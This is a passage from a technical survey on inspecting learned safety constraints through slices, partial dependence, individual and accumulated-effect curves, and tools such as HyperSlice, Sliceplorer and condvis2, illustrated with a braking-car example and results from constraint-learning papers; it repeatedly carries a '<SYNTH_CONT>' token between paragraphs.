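3. Friction is uniform between 0.2 and 0.9, so the unsafe share is (0.474 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.39.

About 39% of the hidden settings are therefore unsafe at the gap where, on average, the car just stops in time. The same calculation works for any other gap.

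| Boundary at 20 m/s | Gap (m) | Unsafe share at that gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best case | 32.7 | 100% |
| Slice, dry asphalt (μ = 0.8, T = 0.5) | 35.5 | 99% |
| Slice at the average setting (μ = 0.55, T = 1) | 57.1 | 52% |
| Average of c | 63.8 | 39% |
| Slice, packed snow (μ = 0.3, T = 0.5) | 78.0 | 22% |
| At most 5% of settings unsafe | 107.1 | 5% |
| At most 1% of settings unsafe | 120.5 | 1% |
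| Worst case | 131.9 | 0% |

A user who can accept a small risk can draw the contour where q(s) equals a chosen tolerance α. *Bayesian Active Learning of (small) Quantile Sets through Expected Estimator Modification* (Ait Abdelmalek-Lomenech, Bect and Vazquez, 2025) calls the region where the unsafe share is at most α a quantile set (α = 5% in its introductory example). It gives a method for estimating this region when each evaluation is expensive. *Bayesian sequential design of computer experiments for quantile set inversion* (2022) lists nuclear safety, flood defence and pollution control among the applications of related methods that treat some inputs as uncertain.

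The unsafe share is only as accurate as the assumed distribution. At a gap of 107.1 metres, 5% of settings are unsafe, and all of them have friction below 0.3. One seventh of all settings have friction that low, so for a car that spends the winter on such roads, the unsafe share at the same gap is 35%. An overshoot of 1 metre also adds as much to the share as one of 60 metres.

### One curve per recorded case

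Individual conditional expectation plots leave out the averaging step. For each record i, one draws

c_i(s) = c(s, h_i)

as a curve over one shown input. Each curve is a slice anchored at a recorded setting, and the average of all the curves is the partial dependence. Goldstein and colleagues developed these plots to show the differences between cases that the average hides.

Parallel curves mean that the shown input has the same effect in every recorded setting. For the braking car, the curves of c against the gap are parallel lines, because each extra metre of gap lowers c by 1 metre on any road. The curves of c against speed fan out. Around 20 metres per second, an extra metre per second raises c by 3.0 metres at the dry anchor and 7.3 metres at the snow anchor, so a speed limit has to depend on an input that the plot doesn't show.

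Goldstein and colleagues also propose shifting all the curves to start from the same value, which makes differences in shape easier to see and so helps when looking for interactions. But shifting removes each curve's height, so a safety plot needs the unshifted curves to show where each one crosses the threshold.

Like partial dependence, the curves can include unrealistic combinations of inputs, but they can also show where this happens. Goldstein and colleagues mark each curve with a dot at the recorded value. In one simulation, they trained a model on data in which two inputs were never both positive. The curves kept rising where both were positive, and only the absence of dots there showed that the model was extrapolating.

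With thousands of records, the curves merge into a solid band. Britton's program groups similar curves and finds a short rule that describes each group. For a constraint, one such rule might be μ < 0.35. Drawing a random sample of curves also reduces the clutter, but it can drop the few dangerous ones, so the plot should always include the highest. The upper edge of the full band is the worst case over the recorded settings. With two shown inputs, each record produces a surface, so one can overlay the threshold contours as thin lines instead.

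### Accumulated local effects

Accumulated local effects also use an average but avoid most of the unrealistic combinations. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley and Zhu, 2016) introduced the method. It works as follows for one shown input.

1. Divide the input's range into intervals with end points z_0, z_1, …, z_K.
2. For each record in an interval, keep its hidden values and compute how much c changes when the shown input moves from one end of the interval to the other.
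3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

Before the shift, the curve is

A(s) = Σ_k (1/n_k) Σ_i [ c(z_k, h_i) − c(z_{k−1}, h_i) ],

where the first sum runs over the intervals up to s, the second runs over the records in interval k, and n_k is the number of those records. The method suits someone who wants to know how c responds to small changes among states that actually occur.

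Apley and Zhu compared accumulated curves with partial dependence curves on simulated data in which two inputs were almost equal, so most combinations of the two lay far from any record. They trained neural networks on 50 such datasets. The accumulated curves stayed close to the true effects every time, while many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. They also fitted a network to bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The partial dependence curve showed rentals still rising when it felt hotter than 40°C. The accumulated curve peaked at about 26°C and then fell, which is far more plausible.

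Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Model Interpretation*, show that the two methods give the same curve, apart from a vertical shift, when the inputs are independent or when the function is a sum of separate effects. Neither condition holds when the function is the product of two correlated inputs, each with mean zero. Partial dependence on either input is then a flat line, and the accumulated curve is a parabola.

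A simpler alternative is to average c over the records near each shown value, but this mixes the effect of the shown input with the effects of the hidden ones. Suppose half the drivers in a log are on dry asphalt and half are on snow, all react in 0.5 seconds, and nobody on snow exceeds 12 metres per second. At 11 metres per second, the average gap needed is 19.6 metres. At 13 metres per second, only the dry-road drivers remain and the average drops to 17.3 metres, so driving faster wrongly appears safer. Accumulated local effects avoid this error because they compare each driver only with the same driver at a slightly different speed.

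In the same log, raising the speed from 25 to 26 metres per second adds 3.7 metres to the accumulated curve, the correct figure for a dry road. Partial dependence adds 6.5 metres because it includes the snow drivers. The accumulated curve avoids extrapolation by leaving out fast driving on snow, although this is one of the most dangerous combinations the car could meet. The curve also has a mean of zero, so the threshold has no meaning on it. Adding back the average of c restores the units, but the result is still an average and has the same weakness when used as a safety claim.

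### Restricting the worst case

A worst case over impossible combinations is stricter than it needs to be. If H includes the full range of every joint of a robot arm independently, some settings put the arm through its own base. These states lie in the off-data region, and a search for the highest output may well land on one of them. The plot may then mark a usable region as unsafe because of a situation that cannot happen. Chen and colleagues note a related problem in reachability, where engineers sometimes treat some of a system's states as disturbances to save computation and get an overly cautious result.

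The remedy is to let the allowed settings depend on the shown inputs:

c_max(s) = max over h in H(s) of c(s, h).

Suppose the braking car measures friction and cannot exceed 15 metres per second when μ is below 0.3. At 20 metres per second, H(s) then contains only values of μ that are at least 0.3, and the worst-case boundary falls from 131.9 metres to 20.39/0.3 + 30 = 98.0 metres. Azzimonti and colleagues' definition covers any closed and bounded set of inputs, but their method for rotated axes assumes the set is a box.

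Physical limits and enforced rules are the best grounds for excluding a setting. When they are not enough, one can keep only the settings for which the full state, including the shown inputs, lies within a chosen distance of a recorded state. The overlay in the previous section used a similar distance for the hidden inputs alone. Restricting the settings in this way removes most impossible ones, but it also removes real dangers that the log does not contain. If drivers slow down on snow out of habit, the restriction excludes snow at 20 metres per second, although another driver could go that fast. Plotting the maximum with and without this restriction shows how much it matters. In the area between the two boundaries, the constraint classes only unrecorded combinations as unsafe, and someone has to decide whether they can occur.

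### Why a searched maximum is too low

The braking formula has its maximum at a corner, but a network can have many separate peaks, so software has to search for the highest one. Every value it finds is the value of c at some allowed setting, so the true maximum is at least that high. A search that stops early makes the unsafe region too small, which is the dangerous kind of error. For the best-case plot, the minimum found may be too high, which makes the region that is unsafe in every setting look too large.

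Random sampling of the inputs that are not shown can miss unsafe settings. Suppose someone tests 100 random settings of the braking car at each gap. At 120.5 metres, only 1% of settings are unsafe, so there is a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) that all 100 tests come back safe. The plot would then mark that gap as safe, although it is more than 11 metres short of the worst-case boundary.

Azzimonti and colleagues use a local search, which climbs from a starting setting until it can go no higher, and they warn that it may miss the highest peak. Starting from several settings makes the result more reliable but takes longer, and on a 200 × 200 grid even one search per point means 40,000 searches. To save time, they start each search from the best setting found at a neighbouring point, or compute the maximum at a few points and interpolate between them. Reusing a neighbour's setting can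 keep the search on one peak while a higher one appears elsewhere, and interpolating can smooth over a peak between the computed points.

Repeating the search with more starting settings, say twice as many, is a useful test. If the boundary moves, the first search was inadequate. If it doesn't move, the true maximum could still be higher, because every search might have missed the same narrow peak. Only an argument that covers all of H can give an upper limit, as it did for the braking car, where c always falls with friction and rises with reaction time.

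## Exploring many slices at once

Nobody can look at every slice of a constraint with more than a few inputs. With 9 inputs there are 9 × 8/2 = 36 pairs of axes. Each pair leaves 7 hidden inputs, and trying only 5 values of each gives 5⁷ = 78,125 anchors per pair, or about 2.8 million slices in total. At one second per slice, seeing them all would take more than a month of continuous viewing. Computing each slice on a 200 × 200 grid would take about 112 billion evaluations of the network in total.

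Five values per input is also coarse. For friction between 0.2 and 0.9, the two lowest values would be 0.2 and 0.375. With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the braking boundary at 20 metres per second falls by 48 metres between these two values.

### All pairs through one point

HyperSlice, which Jarke van Wijk and Robert van Liere introduced in 1993, draws every pairwise slice through one anchor and lets the viewer move that anchor. It arranges N inputs in an N × N matrix of panels, so 9 inputs fill 81 panels. Panels on the diagonal show curves over a single input, and the rest show slices over two inputs. Each pair appears twice, with its axes swapped. The anchor is at the centre of every panel.

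The viewer moves the anchor by dragging a panel. As van Liere and van Wijk explain in their follow-up article, this changes the two inputs on that panel's axes. Panels that share one of those axes slide along with it, and the program recomputes the rest.

The braking car has 4 inputs, which form 6 pairs. Suppose the anchor is a gap of 50 metres at 20 metres per second, with μ = 0.8 and T = 0.5. As the viewer drags towards lower μ in the friction panel, the boundary in the gap–speed panel rises. It passes over the anchor when μ falls below 0.51, which shows the viewer the minimum friction the car needs at this gap and speed.

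Viewers can easily get lost among many inputs, so they can also mark interesting points and move the anchor along a path between them. Another control rotates the slices around the anchor, so that a panel cuts diagonally through several inputs. One of van Liere and van Wijk's examples computes the eccentricity of a satellite's orbit from four inputs. The contour where eccentricity equals 1 separates closed orbits from those that escape, much as the threshold contour separates safe states from unsafe ones.

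HyperSlice shows only one anchor at a time, so the viewer has to remember the others. The panels also shrink as inputs are added. On a screen 1,080 pixels high, 9 inputs leave 120 pixels for each panel.

### Many anchors in one panel

*Sliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Sedlmair and Möller, 2017) uses one-dimensional slices instead of two-dimensional ones to show many anchors together. The program has one panel per input, with one curve per anchor in each panel. Pointing at a curve highlights the curves from the same anchor in the other panels.

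The anchors come from a Sobol sequence, a list of points that covers a space evenly. This is the main difference from individual conditional expectation plots, which use recorded states. Sobol anchors put many curves in the off-data region, so recorded states are a better default for a learned constraint, but Sobol anchors are useful for seeing how the network extrapolates.

Hundreds of curves in one panel can hide each other's shapes. In a panel with 500 curves from a five-input test function, it was hard to tell whether the curves were bowl-shaped or a mix of rising and falling lines. The program then coloured similar curves alike, which revealed a rising group, a falling group and a group with very low values.

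The curves are good for spotting effects that go in the wrong direction. Torsney-Weir and colleagues trained four models to predict Boston house prices from 13 inputs. Most curves for the support vector machine with a polynomial kernel showed prices rising with the crime rate, which makes little sense. Some curves for a neural network with one hidden layer did the same, but none did for a network with two hidden layers. In a braking constraint, a curve that shows danger falling as speed rises would be a similar warning sign.

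Small features are easy to miss. For another five-input test function, most curves lay near 10, and only one dipped close to the minimum of 0. A viewer could miss a small unsafe pocket in the same way. If 1% of anchors would reveal the pocket, a viewer needs 299 random anchors to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

### Overlaid outlines

*Hypersliceplorer* (Torsney-Weir, Möller and colleagues, 2018) restores the second axis by drawing only outlines. The program slices polytopes, which are flat-sided solids in any number of dimensions. It requires the solid's surface as a mesh of simplices, which generalise triangles to higher dimensions. The program calculates where the slicing plane cuts each simplex, and the resulting line segments form the outline. Outlines take up little space, so each panel can show 50 anchors, and the viewer can click on one to isolate it.

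One of their case studies is similar to checking whether a constraint forbids too much. Physicists sometimes need polynomials that are positive between 0 and 1. A convenient way to guarantee this is to write the polynomial in Bernstein form and allow only positive coefficients. This excludes some positive polynomials, but the physicists in the case study assumed that the loss was small. The slices showed that it was large, and they concluded that they needed another method.

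The program has been slow in higher dimensions. Slicing a sphere in five dimensions with 12,886 simplices, for all 10 pairs at 1,000 anchors, took 36 hours. Torsney-Weir and colleagues had also tested it only on convex hulls, which fill in any dents in a shape. The braking car's unsafe set has such a dent, because its dry-road boundary curves upwards from 0 metres at a standstill to 72.3 metres at 30 metres per second. A convex hull would replace that curve with a straight line, so at 20 metres per second it would mark every gap below 48.2 metres as unsafe, when the true boundary is 35.5 metres. A learned constraint doesn't need a mesh, because plotting software can draw the threshold contour for each anchor directly and overlay the lines.

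### How the designs compare

In the *Sliceplorer* paper, Torsney-Weir and colleagues compared one-dimensional slices with HyperSlice and three topological views: contour trees, topological spines and a method by Samuel Gerber and colleagues. A topological view shows how a function's peaks, valleys and saddle points connect, but usually not where they lie along each input.

The comparison covered nine tasks, adapted from an existing list for discrete data. The paper refers to eight datasets but names seven: three mathematical functions with 2, 5 and 6 inputs, a neural network and a support vector machine trained on Boston house prices, and two three-dimensional volumes. Software errors prevented some techniques from displaying some datasets.

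Torsney-Weir and colleagues rated every technique from 0 to 3, and four visualisation experts then did the same. A score of 0 meant that the technique could not do the task, 1 that it required major interaction, 2 that it required little interaction and 3 that it supported the task directly. Each cell below gives the authors' score followed by the experts' average, and the last column gives the highest score that any of the topological views received.

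| Task | One-dimensional slices | HyperSlice | Topological views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the value at a given input | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 0 |
| Find where the function reaches a given value | 3 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 3 / 1 |
| Estimate a summary, such as the variance | 2 / 2 | 0 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Find peaks and valleys | 3 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 2 |
| Find the range of outputs | 3 / 2 | 1 / 2 | 3 / 1 |
| Describe the function's shapes | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 2 |
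| Find regions with unusual shapes | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| Group regions with similar shapes | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| See how inputs combine | 1 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 0 / 0 |

(The accompanying website, *Sliceplorer evaluation results*, gives the authors' score for one-dimensional slices on the third task as 3.)

HyperSlice was best at showing how inputs combine because it was the only technique that plotted two inputs on its axes. Topological views matched one-dimensional slices at finding peaks and valleys. Topological views could also help count the separate peaks in a constraint's danger level, but the picture can depend heavily on how much minor detail the software filters out. Gerber's method produced three very different graphs of a function of only two inputs when the filter setting was changed.

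Torsney-Weir and colleagues adapted the tasks and scored their own tool, Sliceplorer, so their ratings deserve some suspicion. They gave one-dimensional slices 24 of 27 possible points and HyperSlice 11. The experts' averages add up to 17 and 12, a much smaller lead. There were only four experts, and the published averages don't show how far they disagreed. The experts also said they needed to know more about the topological views to interpret them, and Torsney-Weir and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for those views may be too low. All the scores are opinions about how well a technique supports a task, and they do not measure whether viewers reached correct answers.

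Adding up the scores also treats the nine tasks as equally important. Someone checking a safety boundary mainly needs to find where the function exceeds the threshold and how inputs combine to push it there. The experts rated one-dimensional slices one point higher for the first task and HyperSlice one point higher for the second, so it makes sense to use both. Torsney-Weir and colleagues recommend one-dimensional slices as a "first pass", followed by HyperSlice for the inputs that matter. Inputs should be dropped only provisionally, because an input may matter only at anchors that nobody has drawn.

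### Slices linked to the data

The R packages *condvis* (2016) and *condvis2* (2021) show one slice at a time, with the nearby training data drawn on top. Small plots next to the slice show the hidden inputs, with a cross marking the anchor. Clicking elsewhere in one of these plots moves the anchor and redraws the slice.

In *condvis*, O'Connell and colleagues pair the hidden inputs to help the viewer avoid combinations that never occur. For each pair of numeric inputs, the program divides the area of the data's convex hull by the area of the enclosing rectangle. A ratio near 1 means the data fill the rectangle, so two separate histograms would be as informative as a scatterplot. A low ratio means many combinations are missing, so the program gives these pairs priority for a shared scatterplot. If drivers slow down on snow, speed and friction would be one of these pairs whenever both are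 hidden.

The overlay depends on how the program measures nearness to a slice. After rescaling the inputs, *condvis2* offers three distances between a record's hidden values and the anchor:

- The maximum norm, which is the default, takes the largest difference in any one input.
- Euclidean distance combines all the differences by squaring them, adding them up and taking the square root.
- Gower distance adds up the numeric differences, each as a fraction of that input's range, and adds 1 for every category that doesn't match.

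The choice of distance matters more as the number of hidden inputs grows. Suppose a record differs from the anchor by 0.6 standard deviations in each of 7 hidden inputs, and the cut-off σ is 1. Its maximum-norm distance is 0.6, so it appears with a similarity score of 0.4. Its Euclidean distance is 1.59, so it doesn't appear at all. Gower distance is useful when there are many categories, because the other two distances exclude any record that doesn't match the anchor in every category.

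According to Hurley and colleagues, *condvis2* works for up to about 30 inputs and 100,000 records. For larger problems, they recommend choosing the most important inputs and leaving the others at fixed values throughout. The Ant robot has 113 state inputs, so this would fix 83 of them. An anchor taken from a recorded state would then no longer fully match that state.

### Choosing anchors automatically

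A tour in *condvis2* is a series of anchors that the program selects and visits in turn. There are five main kinds.

| Tour | Anchors |
|---|---|
| randomPath | Records chosen at random |
| kmeansPath | The means of clusters of records |
| kmedPath | The medoids of clusters |
| lofPath | Records where a model's prediction is furthest from the measured value |
| diffitsPath | Records where two models' predictions differ most |

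The program orders the anchors so that similar ones follow each other. It can also insert intermediate anchors to make the changes smoother, although these may be combinations that never occurred.

**Cluster centres** are the natural way to cover ordinary operation. In a dataset of decathlon results, slices through cluster means had about as many records nearby as slices through medoids (23.3 and 22.4 on average). But a mean need not be a real record, and on simulated data with independent, uniformly distributed inputs, slices through cluster means averaged only 0.9 nearby records, so some had none. Even on the real datasets, tours of 30 slices came near only about a quarter of the records, and rare conditions are the most likely to be left out.

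**States along a trajectory** show how the boundary moves while the machine operates. If the braking car keeps the same speed and gap as the road changes from asphalt to snow, it stays at the same point on successive gap–speed slices while the boundary moves past it, which a single plot of the car's path could not show. One trajectory covers very few conditions, so a recorded near miss is usually more informative than an uneventful drive.

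**States near the threshold** are those with the smallest difference between c and τ. Slices through these states show which small changes would move them across the threshold. To avoid choosing ten nearly identical states, one can cluster the hundred closest and take each cluster's medoid. Choosing states near the threshold cannot find confident mistakes, where the network gives a dangerous state a very low score.

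**Disagreements between models** help locate parts of the boundary that the training data do not determine. One can train the same network twice from different random starting weights, then choose states that one version permits and the other forbids. The *condvis2* tour considers only recorded states, so finding disagreements in the off-data region also requires generated states. Two networks can agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from the same biased demonstrations.

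The lack-of-fit tour needs some adaptation, because there is usually no measured danger to compare with a learned constraint's output. Useful substitutes are states from safe demonstrations that c forbids and known failures that it permits. Hurley and colleagues used the original tour to examine a decision tree that diagnoses glaucoma, an eye disease. One of the tree's errors was a healthy patient well inside the region it classed as diseased. A random forest classified this patient correctly, but its surface was rough around that point, so its answer was not very reassuring either.

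### Tilted slices and hidden holes

An unsafe pocket may be easiest to see in a slice whose axes combine several inputs. In *A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data*, Laa, Cook and Valencia (2019) animate a plane that turns continuously as it cuts through a cloud of points. Each frame highlights the points close to the plane and fades the others. A solid ball and a hollow one look much alike when all their points are flattened onto a screen, but a slice through the middle shows which one is hollow.

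They also applied the method to classifiers of Italian wines. For a classifier with three inputs, the slices showed that the boundary around one class was a sphere, which was not visible in the flattened view. For another with five inputs, the boundary looked almost straight in the flattened view, but the slices showed that it curved near the centre.

To use the tour on a constraint, one can generate many states, evaluate c at each and keep only the safe ones. A hole in the resulting cloud of points is an unsafe pocket surrounded by safe states.

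The slices have to become thicker as the number of inputs grows, or they contain too few points. Laa and colleagues set the thickness to

h = ε^(1/(p−2)),

where p is the number of inputs, h is the largest allowed distance from the plane as a fraction of the cloud's radius, and ε is 0.1 by default. This gives 0.1 for 3 inputs and 0.46 for 5. For 9 inputs it gives 0.72, and the slice then takes in about 27% of a uniformly filled ball. At that thickness, a small hole could easily disappear behind the points around it.

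A viewer may also have to watch for a long time before the plane reaches a revealing angle. In *Hole or Grain?* (2020), Laa, Cook and colleagues automate the search. They divide the plane into bins and compare the share of points in each bin inside the slice, in_k, with the share outside it, out_k. The score for a hole is

I = Σ_k (out_k − in_k),

counting only the bins where the difference exceeds the expected noise. The program turns the plane to increase this score. Swapping the two shares finds unusually dense spots instead. The method assumes a roughly spherical cloud and a fairly small number of inputs, because the number of points it needs grows exponentially with the dimension.

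### Choosing the pairs

Hurley and colleagues suggest choosing axes by measuring how important each input is and how strongly each pair interacts. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Of the six pairs in the braking formula, only speed with friction and speed with reaction time interact. Gap and speed do not, yet they make the best plot for a driver. An interaction score should therefore be used to add pairs to the list, not to remove pairs that people can judge.

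A single curve can describe an interaction that is linear in one of its inputs or is a product of two separate functions. *SAILS* (2026) tests for these two cases first, and only the remaining interactions need a two-dimensional plot. Both braking interactions, vT and v²/(2μg), are simple enough for a curve.

*FINCH* (2025) explains the combined effect of more than two inputs by adding one input at a time. In a bicycle rental example, it starts with a curve over the hour of the day, then restricts the data to weekends and then to winter. The previous curve stays visible in a paler colour, so the viewer can see what each step changed. The same approach could show which hidden input makes a constraint's boundary move between two anchors.

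Newer software can also reduce the computation each plot needs. The Julia package in *Adaptive visualization for enumerative problems* (2026) concentrates its evaluations in the interesting parts of the plane instead of using a regular grid. It can plot categories as well as numbers, so it should suit a map of safe and unsafe verdicts. Like any sampling method, it can miss a pocket that falls between its first samples.

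*ExaTune* (2026) maps how a model's performance depends on its training settings, combining heat maps, one-dimensional slices and other views in one dashboard. Each one-dimensional slice varies one setting and holds the others at their best values. This suits someone tuning a model, but the equivalent for a safety constraint would be to anchor the slice at the safest state, where dangers are least likely to show.

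### A working set for a first inspection

For a constraint with 9 inputs, about 30 plots are enough for a first look. The main pair in the table below is the one whose boundary the viewer can best judge from experience, such as gap and speed.

| Plots | Number | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| One panel per input, each with 50 curves anchored at recorded states | 9 | Find the inputs that matter and any effects that run the wrong way |
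| All pairs of the four most important inputs, at the medoid of the data | 6 | See how inputs combine |
| The main pair at the medoids of four clusters | 4 | Check the boundary in ordinary conditions |
| The main pair at three states near the threshold | 3 | See which small changes reverse the verdict |
| The main pair at three states where two trained networks disagree | 3 | Find parts of the boundary that the data do not determine |
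| The main pair at five moments in a recorded near miss | 5 | See when the machine crossed the boundary and which input moved it |

With 200 points per curve and 200 × 200 points per slice, the whole set takes 930,000 evaluations, which is practical on an ordinary computer. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. For example, four cluster medoids are too few for a machine that works in ten distinct environments. If a constraint has no near misses on record, a near miss has to be simulated.

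The one-dimensional panels should come first because they determine which four inputs go into the pairwise slices. If a slice looks wrong, the viewer can move its anchor one hidden input at a time until the problem disappears, which identifies the input responsible. It also helps to save every anchor, so that a second reviewer can start with the conditions the first never looked at. *condvis2* can return a table of all the visited anchors on exit.

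## What published plots of learned constraints have shown

Most published plots of learned constraints come from experiments in which the true constraint is known. The researchers write a constraint, train a simulated expert to obey it, and check whether an algorithm can recover it from the expert's behaviour. They can therefore draw the learned boundary next to the true one, and they know from the start which inputs to put on the axes. Someone inspecting a constraint learned from real demonstrations has no true boundary for comparison and doesn't know in advance which inputs to plot.

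The main examples date from 2020 to 2025. The older algorithms are now mostly of historical interest, but the ways of dealing with inputs that are not on the axes are still current. The 2026 slices of a racing car and a drone described earlier also fix such an input.

### Constraints small enough to draw whole

Kim and colleagues gave some of their learned constraints so few inputs that one plot could show the whole function. Their simulated four-legged robot had a state of about 30 numbers and was rewarded for moving in the positive x direction. In one experiment, its speed had to stay at or below 0.75, and the learned constraint was a linear function of speed alone. In another, it had to stay where 0.5x − y ≤ 0, which is one side of a slanted line through the origin, and the learned constraint was a linear function of the two position coordinates.

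With these restrictions, learning the constraints means finding one cut-off for speed and one straight line for position. The researchers drew the learned position line over the true one as training progressed, and the two converged. They also ran their own version of the method from *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, adapted to long tasks. The table gives the error of each learned constraint.

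| True constraint | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed at most 0.75 | 0.249 | 0.006 | 0.246 |
| 0.5x − y at most 0 | 0.052 | 0.000 | 0.311 |

A learned boundary can look nearly right while the resulting behaviour is still far from the expert's. After one round, the error of the position constraint was only 0.052, but the robot trained under it collected 569 less reward per run than the expert. After ten rounds, it collected 72 more than the expert. Some of the early gap may have come from the robot's training rather than the constraint.

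Restricting a constraint's inputs can make it permit unsafe behaviour, as the braking car illustrates. Suppose the experts drive on dry asphalt at 10 to 30 metres per second and sometimes leave only the gap they need. If the constraint can depend only on the gap, it reduces to a single minimum distance. That minimum can't exceed 11.4 metres, because a larger one would forbid gaps the experts left at 10 metres per second. At 30 metres per second the car needs 72.3 metres, so the constraint permits gaps that are up to 60.9 metres too short. A plot of the constraint would show a clean step at 11.4 metres, with no sign that this distance is unsafe at higher speeds.

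Kim and colleagues avoided this problem because they had written the true constraints and knew which inputs mattered. Their plots are good evidence that the algorithm finds the right boundary once someone has supplied the right inputs, but not that it would have picked out speed from 30 candidate inputs. When the researchers added random noise to the expert's demonstrated actions, the algorithm no longer recovered the exact constraint, although the resulting policy earned more reward than the noisy expert and was just as safe.

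A designer who restricts a constraint's inputs can test that choice by training a second constraint on all the inputs. If the second separates the expert's states from the learner's much better on new data, the first may be missing something important. But the second might also have picked up a harmless habit of the expert, so the designer needs to look more closely before adding inputs.

### One line per action

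*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* includes a constraint that depends on the action. A simulated cart balances a pole and can push left or right at every step. The constraint takes only the cart's position and the action as inputs, so two curves over position, one for each action, show the whole function.

In the easier of two tasks, the cart had to stay at positions of 0.2 or more. This constraint doesn't depend on the action, so both curves should be high to the left of 0.2 and low to the right. In the harder task, the cart was not allowed to push right at positions of 1 or more, or left at positions of −1 or less. So the curve for pushing right should be high only at the right end, and the curve for pushing left only at the left end.

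Averaging over the action, as a partial dependence plot would, makes the plot of the harder task misleading. If both actions are equally common, the average is 0.5 at each end and 0 in the middle, so both ends look moderately dangerous whichever action is taken. The viewer can't see that pushing back towards the centre is allowed.

The researchers measured the mean squared difference between the learned and true constraints over 49 positions and both actions. They compared their method with one by Anwar and colleagues and another adapted from imitation learning. The last row of the table, which is not from the paper, gives the lowest error possible for a constraint that returns the same number for every input.

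| Method | Stay at 0.2 or more | Stay near the middle |
|---|---|---|
| New method | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Adapted imitation learning | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Anwar and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Best flat line | 0.25 | 0.21 |

On the harder task, both older methods did worse than a flat line, meaning a constraint that ignores its inputs. This is easy to miss in a table that omits the flat line's error, since 0.25 sounds small. A plot of the two curves makes the failure more obvious. The same architecture reached an error of 0.00 on both tasks when the researchers trained it directly on the true constraint, so the size of the network wasn't the problem.

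An error of 0.08 could mean either that about 8 of the 98 points are completely wrong or that every point is off by about 0.28. The curves can distinguish these cases, but the published ones are averages over five training runs. If each run placed a sharp step at a different position between 0.8 and 1.2, the average would be a gradual slope that none of the runs had learned. Plotting the five curves separately would show whether this happened.

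### Highway plots without a right answer

Nobody can write down the true constraint behind human driving, so a plot of a constraint learned from real traffic has to be checked another way. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* describes a constraint learned from about 100 recorded highway trajectories. Its two inputs were the car's speed and the centre-to-centre distance to the vehicle in front, so a single plot again showed the whole function. The plot showed the constraint averaged over five training runs, with the recorded states overlaid as red points.

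All three methods learned that faster cars need larger gaps. At 20 metres per second, each put the boundary at roughly 60 to 80 metres. Near 40 metres per second, the new method put it at 125 to 150 metres and the two older ones at 160 to 180. At those speeds, a car covers these distances in about 3 to 4.5 seconds.

The overlay showed that both older methods assigned high danger to more of the states that real drivers had been in than the new method did. They also marked some very large gaps as dangerous, as if staying far behind another car were unsafe. A viewer can spot this kind of mistake without knowing the true constraint. The new method did not make it, possibly because its training explicitly limits the danger it assigns to the experts' trajectories.

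On dry asphalt with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, the braking formula gives a stopping distance of 35.5 metres at 20 metres per second and 121.9 metres at 40, more than three times as far. The distance at the learned boundary only about doubles over the same range. The learned rule is therefore closer to a constant time gap, which suits drivers who follow moving traffic and don't expect the car ahead to stop instantly.

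The learned gap is also longer than the commonly recommended two seconds, which Liu and colleagues mention in their benchmark. At 20 metres per second, a two-second gap is 40 metres, which the learned constraint would forbid. The plot doesn't show whether the constraint is too strict or the recorded drivers had plenty of room.

Another plot in the same paper shows a constraint on lane changes, learned from about 1,000 trajectories. Its axes are the distance to the centre of the target lane and the car's sideways speed. At 10 metres from the lane, the constraint permitted only movement towards it at 1 metre per second or more, and at 2.5 metres it permitted any sideways speed. The researchers considered this reasonable, and it is a reasonable description of lane changing. But they had selected lane changes with no other vehicles nearby, so moving away from the target lane was pointless but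 not obviously dangerous. The constraint's high values for such movement probably reflect the drivers' goal of reaching the other lane rather than a danger.

### A maze from one task and from ten

Kim and colleagues also placed their four-legged robot in a maze with walls it could walk through. Each step inside a wall counted as a violation. The experts made their way from one of two starting points to one of ten goals in the rightmost column, and each goal counted as a separate task. The constraint depended on the robot's position. (The paper calls it linear in one place and a deep network in another. It must have been a network, since a linear function cannot trace the walls of a maze.)

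To draw the learned constraint, the researchers sampled 100,000 random points in each grid cell, averaged the network's outputs and marked the cell as a wall if the average exceeded 0.5. The network trained on one task produced nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. The network trained on all ten tasks approximately recovered the true walls.

Training ten separate networks and combining their outputs by average or maximum also failed, probably because a network trained on a single task tends to mark as forbidden every cell that its own expert did not enter. If only one expert in ten passes through a safe cell, nine networks mark it as forbidden and the average is about 0.9. Taking the maximum is even stricter, since one network is enough to rule out a cell. When a single network trains on all the data, that one expert's visits count as evidence that the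 cell is safe.

Averaging over a cell also hides anything smaller than the cell. If the network returns 0.9 over 40% of a cell and 0.1 over the rest, the average is 0.42, and the plot shows the cell as open. A robot crossing the cell could enter the forbidden part. Colouring each cell by the share of points above the threshold would reveal such cases without extra computation.

Kim and colleagues prove that recovering a constraint exactly takes as many distinct optimal experts as there are state-action pairs, and none of these experts may be a mixture of the others. A maze of 100 cells with 4 moves in each would need 400 experts. An approximate map from only 10 tasks is therefore a good result, but a viewer should expect mistakes in cells that the experts had no reason to enter.

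### Averages on a known axis

In their benchmark, Liu and colleagues kept all the inputs. For each of five simulated robots, they plotted the learned constraint's partial dependence on the robot's x position, which is its average over the other inputs at each x. They had used x position to define the true constraint. Beside each curve, they placed a histogram of the x positions the trained robot visited during testing. Their method learns a distribution of danger values for each state instead of one value, so they also plotted samples from that distribution as points. The learned constraint is uncertain where the points are widely scattered.

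The same paper reports how often each robot broke the true constraint after training under the learned one.

| Robot | Inputs (state + action) | True constraint | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 18 + 6 | x at least −3 | 0% |
| Ant | 113 + 8 | x at least −3 | 2% |
| Walker | 18 + 6 | x at least −3 | 7% |
| Pendulum | 4 + 1 | x at least −0.015 | 39% |
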